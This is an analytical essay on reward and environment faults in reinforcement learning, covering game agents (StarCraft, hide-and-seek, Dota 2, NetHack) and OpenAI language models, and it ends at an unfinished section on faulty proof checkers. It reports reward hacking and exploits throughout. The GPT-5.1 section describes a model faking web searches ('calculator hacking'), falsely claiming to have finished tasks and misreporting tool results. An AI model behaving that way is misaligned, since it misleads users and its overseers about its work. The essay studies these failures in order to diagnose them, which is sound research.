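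Without shaping, the reward presumably came only from results. Samvelyan and colleagues offer such an option, which gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the team used something similar, the rising reward was accurate, because its side was winning more often. The win rate would expose shield farming, but here it would have looked just as good as the reward, and the team could have found out who was doing the fighting only by watching the play. The benchmark can save replays for this.

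Dharna and colleagues are not quite consistent about the order of the two StarCraft stories. At the end of the shield story, they write that the agents broke the simulator after the team had patched the shield exploit. But Foerster places the escape in the "first experiments", which had no reward for damage, and the shield exploit requires one. The most natural reading is that the agents ran away first and learned to farm shields later. Both accounts would be right if Foerster meant the first unshaped experiments and these followed some shaped ones. His version probably deserves more weight because it is first-hand, whereas the sentence about the patch is the collection's own link between the stories. The order doesn't affect the diagnosis of either case.

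In this case, the fault was in the environment. The designers rewarded winning, as they intended, but had not expected that something other than their agents might win. The team changed the logic at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

In ordinary StarCraft II, an idle unit that comes under attack fires back without orders. Samvelyan and colleagues also switched this off for the agents' units in the published benchmark, so that the agents would have to discover tactics themselves.

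### Whether the repair decides the label

Dharna and colleagues classify the escape under weaknesses in the environment. They add that it would have counted as hacking the reward function if the researchers had penalised agents for letting the built-in AI take over. The agents' behaviour and the software that produced it would be the same in both cases.

This makes some sense if the reward and the environment together define the task, because changing either can stop the unwanted policy from being the best one. OpenAI could likewise have fixed CoastRunners by rewarding the agent for finishing or by stopping the targets from reappearing. The StarCraft team could have stopped the shields from regrowing, or rewarded the agent only the first time each point of shield disappeared.

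But a label that depends on the repair doesn't identify the cause, and two teams could classify the same incident differently because one of them found it easier to edit the reward. It also hides a practical difference between the repairs. Suppose the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the agents win a share s of the battles they fight themselves, and the built-in AI wins a share q. With a penalty p for leaving the field, the expected rewards are

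fighting: 2s − 1

leaving: 2q − 1 − p

Leaving earns more reward than staying whenever the penalty p is less than 2(q − s), where q is the built-in AI's win rate and s is the agents' own. If the built-in AI wins 70 percent of battles and the untrained agents win 10 percent, any penalty below 1.2 is too small. Once the agents also win 70 percent, any penalty is enough. The penalty therefore has to be large enough for beginners, whereas closing the boundary works at every level of skill.

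### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 40 percent, the seekers cannot move and neither team receives any reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

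In early versions, the playing area had no boundary, and hiders sometimes picked up a wall or box and ran away with it indefinitely, using it as a shield. Dharna and colleagues write that this meant the hiders would always win, while OpenAI's own list of surprising behaviours, reproduced by Packt Hub, describes it as rare. The researchers added walls and a penalty, changing both the environment and the reward. The published penalty is −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. If the software applies it at every step, the penalty for a step outside is ten times the reward for a hidden step, which avoids the problem of a penalty that is too small.

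After about 25 million episodes with the boundary in place, the hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking them down. The seekers learned to climb in using ramps, so the hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the playing area and locked them there. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million episodes the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter, which the researchers called box surfing.

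Box surfing works because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the simulation allows this whether or not the agent is touching the ground. An agent can also grab a box, which attaches the box to it. If it stands on a box, grabs it and applies a force to itself, the two slide along together. The designers had written a simplified rule for movement and had not considered what it would allow an agent to do on top of a box. The hiders eventually learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

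The hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the playing area at just the right angle, and it went through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. This trick depended on how MuJoCo, the underlying physics engine, handles contact between solid objects, whereas the movement rule is part of the researchers' own design. Physics engines calculate contact approximately, in small time steps, and a hard push at an awkward angle can probably make the calculation fail. Seekers exploited the ramps too, by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launching themselves upwards.

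These faults need different repairs. The researchers could stop box surfing by letting agents apply a force only when they are on the ground. That change would not keep the ramps inside the walls; for that, they would need better contact calculations or a rule that returns lost objects.

The rewards would not have shown any of this. One team's gain is the other's loss, so a change in reward shows which team is winning but not how. Baker and colleagues also tracked how far boxes moved and how many the agents locked. Box surfing appeared in these statistics only as a slight increase in box movement, which could have had many causes. The strategy was clear only from watching the agents.

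Whether box surfing was a fault depends partly on the purpose of the experiment. Baker and colleagues count it as the fifth of six strategies that emerged from competition, and they left it in the environment. But in their discussion they also list it, along with hiders running away with boxes, among the "unwanted behaviors" that came from small inaccuracies in the design. Box surfing succeeded as evidence that competition produces new strategies, but it would not get an agent into a real shelter, because an agent standing on a real box has nothing to push against.

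## Two misleading scores in Dota 2 and NetHack

In StarCraft, the reward rose while the agents ran off the battlefield, and watching the games was enough to reveal the problem. Watching would have helped much less with Dota 2 and NetHack. The Dota 2 agent played well despite a serious bug in its reward, while the NetHack agent suddenly played badly although nobody had broken its code.

### A penalty for reaching level 25

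Dota 2 is a computer game for two teams of five. Each player controls a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Heroes earn gold, which buys equipment, and experience, which raises their level. In 2018 the highest level was 25. OpenAI's system for the game, OpenAI Five, used a separate neural network for each hero and learned entirely by playing against itself and its earlier versions.

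On 25 June 2018 OpenAI announced that the system had started to beat amateur teams. The 6 June version had won all its games against a team of OpenAI employees, a team from the audience and a team from Valve, the game's publisher. It also won two of its first three games against a practised amateur team and two of three against a semi-professional one.

In the same announcement, OpenAI (2018) disclosed that the winning code had contained several bugs. One caused rare crashes during training. Another gave a large negative reward for reaching level 25, a level good players want to reach. A chart compared a training run of the winning code with a run in which the team had "simply fixed a number of bugs". In a Reddit summary of the announcement, the pseudonymous writer gwern said the chart showed that the fixes made learning faster.

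OpenAI did not report the size of the penalty, how often heroes incurred it, or any change in how the agents played after the fixes. Since the team fixed several bugs together, the chart can't show how much of the slower learning came from the penalty and how much from, say, the crashes.

Chance also affects scores. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the full account of the project, includes four small training runs with identical settings. They differed by about 2 points on TrueSkill, a rating scale where random play scores 0 and a gap of 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins about 80 percent of games. A modest gap between two runs could therefore be noise.

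Judging by the written objective, the penalty appears to have been an implementation bug. Berner and colleagues list 21 terms in the reward, and none is for a hero's level. Experience earns 0.002 points per unit, so reaching level 25 should have been mildly good for the agent. The list dates from after the bug, but the researchers write that they designed the reward once at the start and made only minor changes later.

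In the same list, killing an enemy hero earns −0.6 points, which looks like a bug but is intentional. A kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the designers wanted to reduce the total reward for it. A reviewer with only the code would have found two suspicious penalties, one for killing enemy heroes and one for reaching the top level, and could not have known that the designers intended the first.

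### How a strong policy can hide a faulty reward

The penalty probably applied rarely, because few heroes would reach the highest level in a short game. OpenAI's four games on 6 June lasted between 15 and 32 minutes, two of them cut short when the human side surrendered, while an average game of Dota 2 takes about 45 minutes. Training games may have lasted longer.

When the penalty did apply, discounting limited how far back it could influence the agent's choices. OpenAI raised the discount factor during training, so that a future reward lost half its weight over five minutes instead of 46 seconds. A penalty ten minutes away counted for about one eight-thousandth of its size at the original setting and a quarter at the final one. The penalty would hardly have affected play in the opening minutes. OpenAI also multiplied rewards by 0.6 for every ten minutes played, because heroes earn far more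 late in the game. If this applied to the faulty penalty too, a hero who reached level 25 after 40 minutes lost only 13 percent of the full penalty.

The other reward terms also discouraged staying below level 25. A hero can do that only by avoiding experience, which comes mostly from the same fights that bring gold. In the published list, 1,000 gold earns a hero 6 points before the adjustment for time, more than the 5 points for winning. Destroying towers and other buildings also earns points. An agent that stopped fighting to stay at level 24 would have lost many of these points and probably the game.

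The reward curve would not have helped much in finding the bug. OpenAI subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, so the ten heroes' rewards added up to zero in every game, with or without the bug. Someone would have had to record the reward terms separately, or look at the reward at the moment a hero reached level 25.

Another possible explanation for the short games is that the bug taught the agent to hurry, since an agent that wins quickly never reaches level 25 and so avoids the penalty. OpenAI described a team that pushed early and went for fast wins, which fits this explanation, but later evidence makes it less likely. According to Berner and colleagues, the training run that produced the agents that beat the world champions began on 30 June 2018, five days after the disclosure. It presumably used the corrected code. Early in that run, the agents also went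 for big early fights and either won in under 20 minutes or lost slowly. The preference for speed therefore seems to arise without the penalty, though only a comparison of runs that differ in that bug alone could settle the question.

In the LessWrong post *Jsevillamol's Shortform*, Jsevillamol (2021) treats the episode as some evidence against the common assumption that small mistakes in an objective grow into large ones under optimisation, because OpenAI got good performance from a "seriously buggy" reward. Jsevillamol calls this evidence "hardly conclusive" and proposes distorting a reward on purpose to see when behaviour breaks.

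An experiment by Berner and colleagues fits the optimistic reading. They trained agents with a reward based only on winning and losing. These agents learned much more slowly but reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, well above the 100 or so of a hand-written program that could beat beginners. So agents can learn a good deal by playing against copies of themselves without the detailed reward, and a mistake in one of that reward's terms need not ruin the result.

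But removing a helpful hint is different from adding a harmful one. In the gridworld, the +5 pit ruined every training run because it was close to the start. The level-25 penalty came at the end of long games, after the agent had collected most of its reward. How early the agent encounters a faulty reward probably matters as much as how wrong the reward is.

### When reward and skill disagree

OpenAI guarded against its own mistakes mainly by measuring skill separately from reward, playing the current agent against a fixed pool of older ones. The two measures could still disagree. While debugging something else, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero. The altered agent won about 55 percent of its games against the original but earned about the same reward. The researchers believe training had missed this improvement because it barely affected the reward. They could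 not explain why zero was special.

The agent also had large weaknesses that its wins against strong opponents did not reveal. In 2019, after it beat the world champions, the team trained a second agent from scratch on the final code. The second agent used about a fifth of the computing power and won more than 98 percent of its games against the final version of the first. The first agent still carried the effects of more than twenty changes made to its network and environment during training, and its skill had levelled off below what training from scratch could reach.

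The second run also had a drop in score that did not come from faulty code. Its reward and TrueSkill rating both fell when the agents began to use Divine Rapier, an expensive item that a hero drops on dying and an enemy can pick up. When the team repeated the run with the item banned, the rating kept improving. The researchers suspect that the item changing hands made rewards too variable for the network to predict reliably. The original run had not shown this problem, perhaps because its agents met the item only after the heroes had begun to share all their rewards equally.

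### The full moon in NetHack

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game drawn in text characters. Much of the research on it uses the software described in Facebook AI's *The NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning*. The software connects the game to learning algorithms and sets seven tasks, one of which is to get a high in-game score. That score reflects things like how many enemies the player defeats and how deep they go in the dungeon, according to *Efficient Models Deep Reinforcement Learning for NetHack Strategies* (Onuki, Tahara and colleagues, 2025).

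In 2024 Bartłomiej Cupiał wrote on social media about a neural network that he and Maciej Wołczyk had been training to play NetHack. Its score had suddenly fallen, by about 40 percent in most accounts, and they suspected their software. This was a sensible first guess, because when a network's score drops on a game that hasn't changed, the cause is probably a change in the code.

The usual way to search for such a fault is to start with one's own code and work outwards:

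1. Going back to last week's version of the code tests whether a recent edit did the damage.
2. Restoring older libraries and drivers tests the software underneath.
3. Moving to another computer tests the hardware and whatever else is peculiar to the first machine.

None of these checks could have restored the old score. NetHack reads the date from the computer's clock and changes its rules slightly when the moon is full, so even an old version of the code on a clean machine follows the rules for the current date. Each check would have correctly found no fault in the software, which would have made the problem look more mysterious.

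Under the full-moon rules, the game displays a message saying the player is lucky and adds a point of luck, which tilts some random outcomes in the player's favour. A person would hardly notice the difference. The network had not trained under these conditions, and the most likely explanation is that it handled an unfamiliar version of the game badly, though it is less obvious why a point of luck would lower the score so much. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because it comes from an informal account and scores in NetHack vary a great deal from game to game.

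The researchers had a system for making their runs repeatable, but it did not set the clock. Programmers usually make a game repeatable by fixing its random seed, the number from which it generates all its dice rolls. That isn't enough in NetHack, because the same dice rolls can have different consequences on different dates. Players who make record-breaking playthroughs with software tools had run into this problem by 2010. One found a seed that would have been almost perfect but worked only at full moon, and the moon was not full at the clock time that generated the seed.

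The timing of the full moon also makes it hard to identify as the cause. NetHack divides the lunar month into eight phases, so its full moon lasts between three and four days. A rerun the next morning gives the same low score, which looks like a lasting fault. Someone who keeps editing the code for the rest of the week may see the score recover and credit the latest edit.

The game worked as its programmers intended and the reward had not changed, but the policy met conditions that were absent from its training. The failure resembles that of Shah and colleagues' agent with the upside-down view, which lost the ability to play. It is not goal misgeneralization in their sense, since nothing suggests that the network competently pursued some other goal. If the test set-up was meant to give repeatable runs, however, it was at fault for letting a result depend on the date, even though every line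 of its code may have been right.

### How much evidence a score provides

A score is weak evidence about whether the code has a bug, because runs with and without bugs can both score well or badly. Suppose that half of all training runs have a serious bug in the reward, and that 80 percent of the clean runs and 60 percent of the faulty ones beat amateurs. A victory then lowers the chance that a run has such a bug only from 50 to 43 percent, and a defeat raises it only to 67 percent. These percentages are invented, but the level-25 bug gives some reason to think that the gap between clean and faulty runs can be small.

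A defeat also doesn't show what to fix. After OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, a professional tournament, in August 2018, the team wrote in OpenAI's *The International 2018 Results* that the agent needed more training, bug fixes and the removal of the last hand-written parts of its behaviour. Any of these shortcomings could have explained the losses. The team ruled out one other possible cause, a recent change to how the game delivers items to heroes.

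Changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed gives much stronger evidence. For the Dota 2 penalty, that would have required two sets of runs that differed only in the reward for level 25, with enough runs in each set to distinguish an effect from the 2 points of chance variation. Even small runs of this kind took about a week each, so OpenAI understandably fixed everything at once. The equivalent test in NetHack needs no training, only setting the computer's clock to a date without a full moon and having the same network play again.

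The hard part in NetHack was thinking of the clock, which nobody had listed among the things that could affect a game. It can help to save, with every score, everything the program could read while it ran, including the date and time, all software versions and the machine's settings. Comparing the records of a good day and a bad day would then show the date as one of the differences, even if nobody had suspected it.

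## Strange output from OpenAI language models, 2019 to 2026

Language models often train on a learned reward, which nobody can read the way they can read the scoring formulas in the game cases. OpenAI has described a model that wrote only sexually explicit text, one that pretended to search the web, and several that kept mentioning goblins. The company attributes the explicit text and the fake searches to bugs, and the goblins to a reward that nobody realised favoured them.

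### GPT-2 and the reversed reward

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried to make OpenAI's language model GPT-2 continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. The model read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and added 24 more. Labellers hired through Scale AI read four continuations of each excerpt and picked the happiest. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model that gives any continuation a score, r, scaled so that the original model's text averaged zero.

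A high score for happiness does not guarantee English sentences. In a trial that used an automatic sentiment score and no other restraint, the model wrote things like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The researchers therefore trained on a modified reward:

R = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the excerpt, y is the continuation, π is the policy in training and ρ is the original model. The logarithm is positive when the policy makes a continuation more likely than the original model did, and β sets how heavily this is penalised. The logarithm's average over the policy's continuations is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The labellers judged only the mood of the text, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on this penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

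During the project, a refactor (a reorganisation of code that should not change what it does) introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt. The instructions had told labellers to treat such text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful, so the reward model had learned to score it very low. With the sign reversed, it earned some of the highest rewards.

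It is less obvious why the text stayed fluent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model continues an excerpt neutrally 69 percent of the time, cheerfully 30 percent, with explicit text 1 percent, and with gibberish once in a million. The reward model gives these continuations scores (r) of 0, 1, −3 and −1, and β is 0.5. When the penalty has its normal sign, the best policy multiplies each original probability by e^(r/β), or by e^(−r/β) if the reward is reversed, and rescales the results to sum to one. When the penalty is reversed, the best policy always writes the same thing.

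| Sign of the reward | Sign of the drift penalty | What the best policy writes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 76% cheerful, 24% neutral |
| Reversed | Normal | 85% explicit, 14% neutral, 1% cheerful |
| Normal | Reversed | Gibberish every time |
| Reversed | Reversed | Gibberish every time |

A reversed penalty rewards the policy for drifting from the original model, especially toward text that model would almost never have written. Always writing gibberish gets 0.5 × log(1,000,000), or about 6.9, from the reversed penalty, while always writing explicit text gets only 2.3. If the reward is reversed too, the totals are 7.9 for gibberish and 5.3 for explicit text. The text therefore stays fluent only if the penalty keeps its normal sign.

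This makes the researchers' own description confusing. They write that the bug flipped the sign of the reward and "also flipped the sign of the KL penalty", which sounds like the bottom row of the table, yet they report natural language. Their account makes sense if the bug reversed the whole of R and separately reversed the penalty inside it. The penalty was then reversed twice and came out as normal:

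−( r + β log(π/ρ) ) = −r − β log(π/ρ)

That would also explain why they expected a flipped reward to produce gibberish, since reversing R once would have reversed the penalty too. They did not publish the faulty code, so this is an inference from the formula and the result.

The penalty could keep the text grammatical without preserving its subject because it allowed a large divergence from the original model. In their sentiment experiments, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β until the KL divergence reached 10 nats (units of natural logarithm). If a policy writes only one kind of text, in the same proportions as the original model, its divergence is ln(1/p), where p is the original model's probability of writing that kind of text. At 10 nats, a policy can therefore write only a kind of text that GPT-2 would originally have produced about once in 22,000 attempts. If the faulty run used the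 same setting, its policy could have turned almost any excerpt into explicit text while staying within the limit.

### Nobody was awake to stop it

The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller halt a training run that was going wrong, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets factory workers stop the production line.

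The suggestion implies that labellers were reading the output while the model trained, as they did in the team's "online" runs. In those runs, the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times on new labels. If the faulty run was one of them, careful labelling would have made the problem worse. Each time a labeller correctly marked explicit text as the worst option, the label would have helped train the reward model to score such text lower, and the reversed sign would have turned that low score into a high reward for the language model.

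Online runs also included comparisons between two continuations from the original model and two from the current policy, to measure how often people preferred the current policy's. With the sign reversed, that rate should have fallen towards zero. An automatic alarm on it, or on the average of r before its sign was changed, could probably have stopped the run without a labeller having to intervene. An alarm on the coded reward would not have worked, because that reward was going up.

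The diagnosis is fairly secure even without the code, because the team had a written objective, the result was nearly the opposite, and a recent software change accounted for the difference. This is the same type of mistake as the gridworld pit with the wrong sign, but it reversed the score of every possible output instead of the score of one square.

Later work suggests that training data, as well as coding errors, can reverse a reward. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that researchers trained a strong reward model further on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single domain. Its preferences then reversed in seven other domains, and more completely than when the researchers trained the underlying language model on the same data. A team that finds a reward favouring the worst answers should therefore check its preference labels as well as its code for sign errors.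 Comparing the reward model's own score with the number that reaches the learning algorithm would separate the two causes, because a sign error in the training code leaves the reward model's scores correct.

### The summaries that copied

Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 human comparisons. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and these made up 98 percent of its sentences on news articles and 71 percent on Reddit posts. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84 percent of the time for news and 96 percent for Reddit.

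Nothing suggests a coding error here. The researchers had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers themselves checked 30 news summaries and 30 Reddit summaries from the trained model and found 29 and 26 accurate, compared with 6 of each from the untrained model. They also suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences because that was quick. That would explain why labellers slightly preferred summaries made by copying the first three sentences of the source to those from the trained model.

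The copying came from a misspecified objective, since the labels rewarded something other than the summaries the researchers wanted. They blamed the quality of their data and planned to collect labels in batches, which would give them more time to check the labellers' work.

### GPT-5.1 and the browser as calculator

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking.

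In a December 2025 post about testing models on real conversations, OpenAI researchers traced the habit to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. They wrote that the habit made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour at deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues later measured how common it was in several models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, but did not describe the faulty code or discuss the cause.

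Such a bug could arise if the designers wanted to reward answers that consulted sources, but the software gave credit for any successful call to the browser. Multiplying 17 by 23 in the browser would then earn as much reward as reading three articles, take less time, and never return a page that contradicted the answer. As with the miscoded pit, whether this would be an implementation bug or a misspecified objective depends on what the designers wrote down. OpenAI called it a "bug", which suggests the fault was in the software, but outsiders can't check this without seeing both the design and the code.

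OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the same behaviour under a different name, "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". That name implies a slightly different purpose from the one the bug would suggest. A model that learned to collect credit for browser calls would use the calculator whether or not an answer needed citations, while one that learned to avoid citations would do so mostly when a real search would have required them. Sorting the cases by whether the question called for sources would help to tell these explanations apart.

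### How simulated deployment found it

To forecast how a new model will misbehave after release, OpenAI replays old conversations with it. Researchers take a sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying information removed, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and a grader, in this case GPT-5 Thinking with a written prompt for each category, counts how often each kind occurs. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations to check their forecasts.

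Williams and colleagues applied their method of simulating deployment to GPT-5.1 in retrospect and concluded that the audit "would have surfaced" calculator hacking before release. They call this limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. However, one passage in OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the impression that the method did catch calculator hacking before release.

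Replaying ordinary conversations can reveal a habit like calculator hacking without anyone having to think of it beforehand, as they would to write a special test. The old conversations do not need to contain the habit either. Those replayed for GPT-5.1 came from GPT-5, and calculator hacking appeared only when GPT-5.1 wrote the replies.

The published rates partly support the bug explanation. For every 100,000 replies, the graders found 11.0 cases of calculator hacking in GPT-5.2 and 35.2 in GPT-5.4. OpenAI shows GPT-5.1's rate on charts and describes it as the highest for any misaligned behaviour. If that comparison covers all the models on the chart, GPT-5.1's rate was above 322 per 100,000, the highest rate that Williams and colleagues list for misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.4. The rate would then have fallen about thirtyfold or more in GPT-5.2, as one would expect if OpenAI had found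 and removed a single fault.

The rise to 35.2 is harder to explain. Perhaps the bug survived in part of the training system, or a second reward also favoured low-effort tool calls. GPT-5.4 might also have learned the habit from text that earlier models had written. Williams and colleagues do not choose among these explanations, but note that rates can vary a lot within a single model's deployment as usage and system prompts change.

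Even a known habit is hard to forecast. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, about a twenty-first of the real rate. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would match GPT-5.2 would have given a closer estimate. The researchers think most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the one real users had. The biggest errors remained when they reran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so a change in what users were asking could not have been the main cause. The simulation used different software to generate replies, and its tools did not always behave as they did for users. Such differences presumably affect a habit of misusing a tool.

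### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains why several of its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company noticed the habit in November 2025, when users were complaining that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation and staff were checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, but OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time.

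After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, mentions of the creatures became more common, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including "Nerdy". Nerdy's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, asked for playful language that would undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses, whereas an internet trend would have spread the word more evenly.

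The concentration pointed to the personality but didn't explain how it produced goblins. The system prompt alone might have been responsible, in which case editing it would fix the problem. To see whether training was responsible, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies that the model had written during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and others without, for the same tasks. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave the replies with those words higher scores in 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

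That percentage is less informative than it looks, because OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number of datasets that fits the percentage is 21, with 16 in favour of the creatures, and a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 75 tries. One such signal would be fairly easy to find among many. But this signal belonged to the personality in which the goblins were concentrated, which makes a coincidence much less likely.

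The comparison also doesn't show exactly what the reward favoured. A reply that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word in the same reply and scoring it again would show whether the word itself raised the score. The researchers who studied self-driving cars recommended a similar test, in which a recorded journey is edited and the returns are compared. OpenAI reports no test of this kind, and it doesn't explain why the model had begun to write about goblins often enough for a reward to reinforce them.

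### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of the mentions came from responses in other settings. The company tracked how often the creatures appeared during training with and without the prompt, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though not necessarily to the same level. For example, goblin mentions might have gone from 10 to 50 per thousand replies with the prompt and from 0.2 to 1 without it. The model was evidently not learning a rule that applied only to one personality.

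OpenAI thinks training on the model's own writing then made the habit stronger. Reinforcement learning makes creature metaphors more common, and some of the resulting replies become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. The next model then starts with a greater tendency to write about goblins. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and unusually many that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

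OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered it with Nerdy. This is the best evidence that the model itself had learned the habit, because neither the Nerdy prompt nor the users who chose it could have caused the mentions.

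OpenAI responded to GPT-5.5's behavior by adding an instruction to Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction discourages the behavior without changing the model's weights. Users spotted it before OpenAI published its explanation, which includes a command for removing it.

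Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests faulty code. The reward favored playful, nerdy answers, which could reasonably mention a goblin, and OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be charming. The problem was repetition, which the reward could not account for because it scored one reply at a time, without measuring how often the same joke appeared in other people's conversations. The objective was therefore misspecified, though a reviewer who checked the reward on individual replies would probably have approved it.

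The spread of goblins beyond the Nerdy setting is a separate fault, since the reward did not favour them elsewhere. As with the agents that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, a habit rewarded in one setting carried over to another where it was not. A better reward for Nerdy would have prevented the spread, but penalising goblins in training everywhere else might have done so too.

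### Whether a bug excuses the behaviour it trained

OpenAI counts calculator hacking as deception regardless of its cause. The GPT-5.4 system card groups it with deceptive behaviours, and Williams and colleagues define it by what the model does, which is to use the browser as a calculator and behave as though it had searched. A user who trusts an answer because it seems to rest on a search is misled whatever the cause.

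Someone who thinks that deception requires intent might disagree. Rewarding superficial browser calls trains the model to make them, but does not specifically train it to give users false beliefs, so the false impression could be a by-product. Williams and colleagues use a stricter test for a related category, "Fabricated Facts", which covers claims that the model presents as true although its chain of thought (its written-out reasoning) indicates otherwise. Their definition of calculator hacking has no such condition, so the rates do not measure how often the model stated in its reasoning that it had not searched.

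Researchers could investigate this by reading the reasoning in the flagged conversations, or by asking the model afterwards whether it had searched. If the model readily admitted that it had only done a sum, the by-product explanation would be more plausible. If it invented sources, or stopped using the trick when users could see its tool calls, the behavior would be hard to describe as anything but deception.

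The bug does not help decide whether the model is deceptive. If a programmer's typo rewarded every browser call in one training run, and a designer chose that rule on purpose in another run with the same software and random seed, the two runs would produce identical networks and answers. It would therefore make little sense to call only one of the models deceptive.

The cause does affect what one should conclude about other models. The GPT-2 episode is poor evidence that language models tend towards obscenity, because the training rewarded obscenity and would have equally rewarded whatever else the labellers had ranked last. Calculator hacking is likewise weak evidence that a correctly rewarded model would fake its searches. It is better evidence that training will turn a small opportunity for dishonesty into a habit, and that the habit can reach millions of users before the developers recognise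 it.

Correcting the code also doesn't change a model already trained with it. OpenAI would need to train GPT-5.1 again or train the habit out. As with the goblins, a habit can reach a successor through recycled text even after the company has removed the original reward.

Similar behaviour remains even if calculator hacking is excused. In GPT-5.4, the graders found four other kinds of dishonesty six to nine times as often, including false claims to have finished a task and answers that hid uncertainty. Williams and colleagues attribute none of these to a bug. Misreported or invented tool results rose from 65 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 207 in GPT-5.4, and this time the simulation's prediction was close, at 198.

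## Apparent breakthroughs that came from faults in the checker

People usually look for a fault when an agent behaves strangely, but a surprisingly good score looks like success. In 2025, the companies DeepSeek and Sakana AI published impressive results that depended partly on faults in their graders.

### A skill that only the smaller model had

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from established results or a few basic axioms. This makes Lean attractive for reinforcement learning, because the grader seems very hard to fool.

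Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained two language models, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters, to write proofs in Lean. A proof earned a reward of 1 if the checking software reported it correct and 0 otherwise. They tested the models on PutnamBench, a set of 658 university competition problems translated into Lean, and counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts passed. Each model had two modes, one that wrote out its reasoning first and one that went straight to the proof.

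| Model and mode | Solved with 32 attempts | With 128 | With 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, no reasoning | 11 | 15 | 23 |
| 671 billion, no reasoning | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| 7 billion, with reasoning | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 671 billion, with reasoning | 22 | 33 | 49 |

The larger model's 49 was a record. Ren and colleagues also reported that the smaller model, without reasoning, unexpectedly solved 13 problems that the larger one had missed, which raised their total to 62. Unlike the larger model's proofs, its proofs often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that deals with the sizes of sets. They described this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". An online overview by damek repeated the finding and suggested a plausible reason, that Lean treats the size of a set and an ordinary whole number as different types.

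The scores gave some reason for doubt. On the four other benchmarks in the paper, the larger model beat the smaller one when neither wrote out its reasoning, and the smaller model did better with reasoning than without. Both patterns reversed on PutnamBench. Without the 13 extra problems, the smaller model would have solved 10, close to the 11 it solved with reasoning.

### How the false proofs passed

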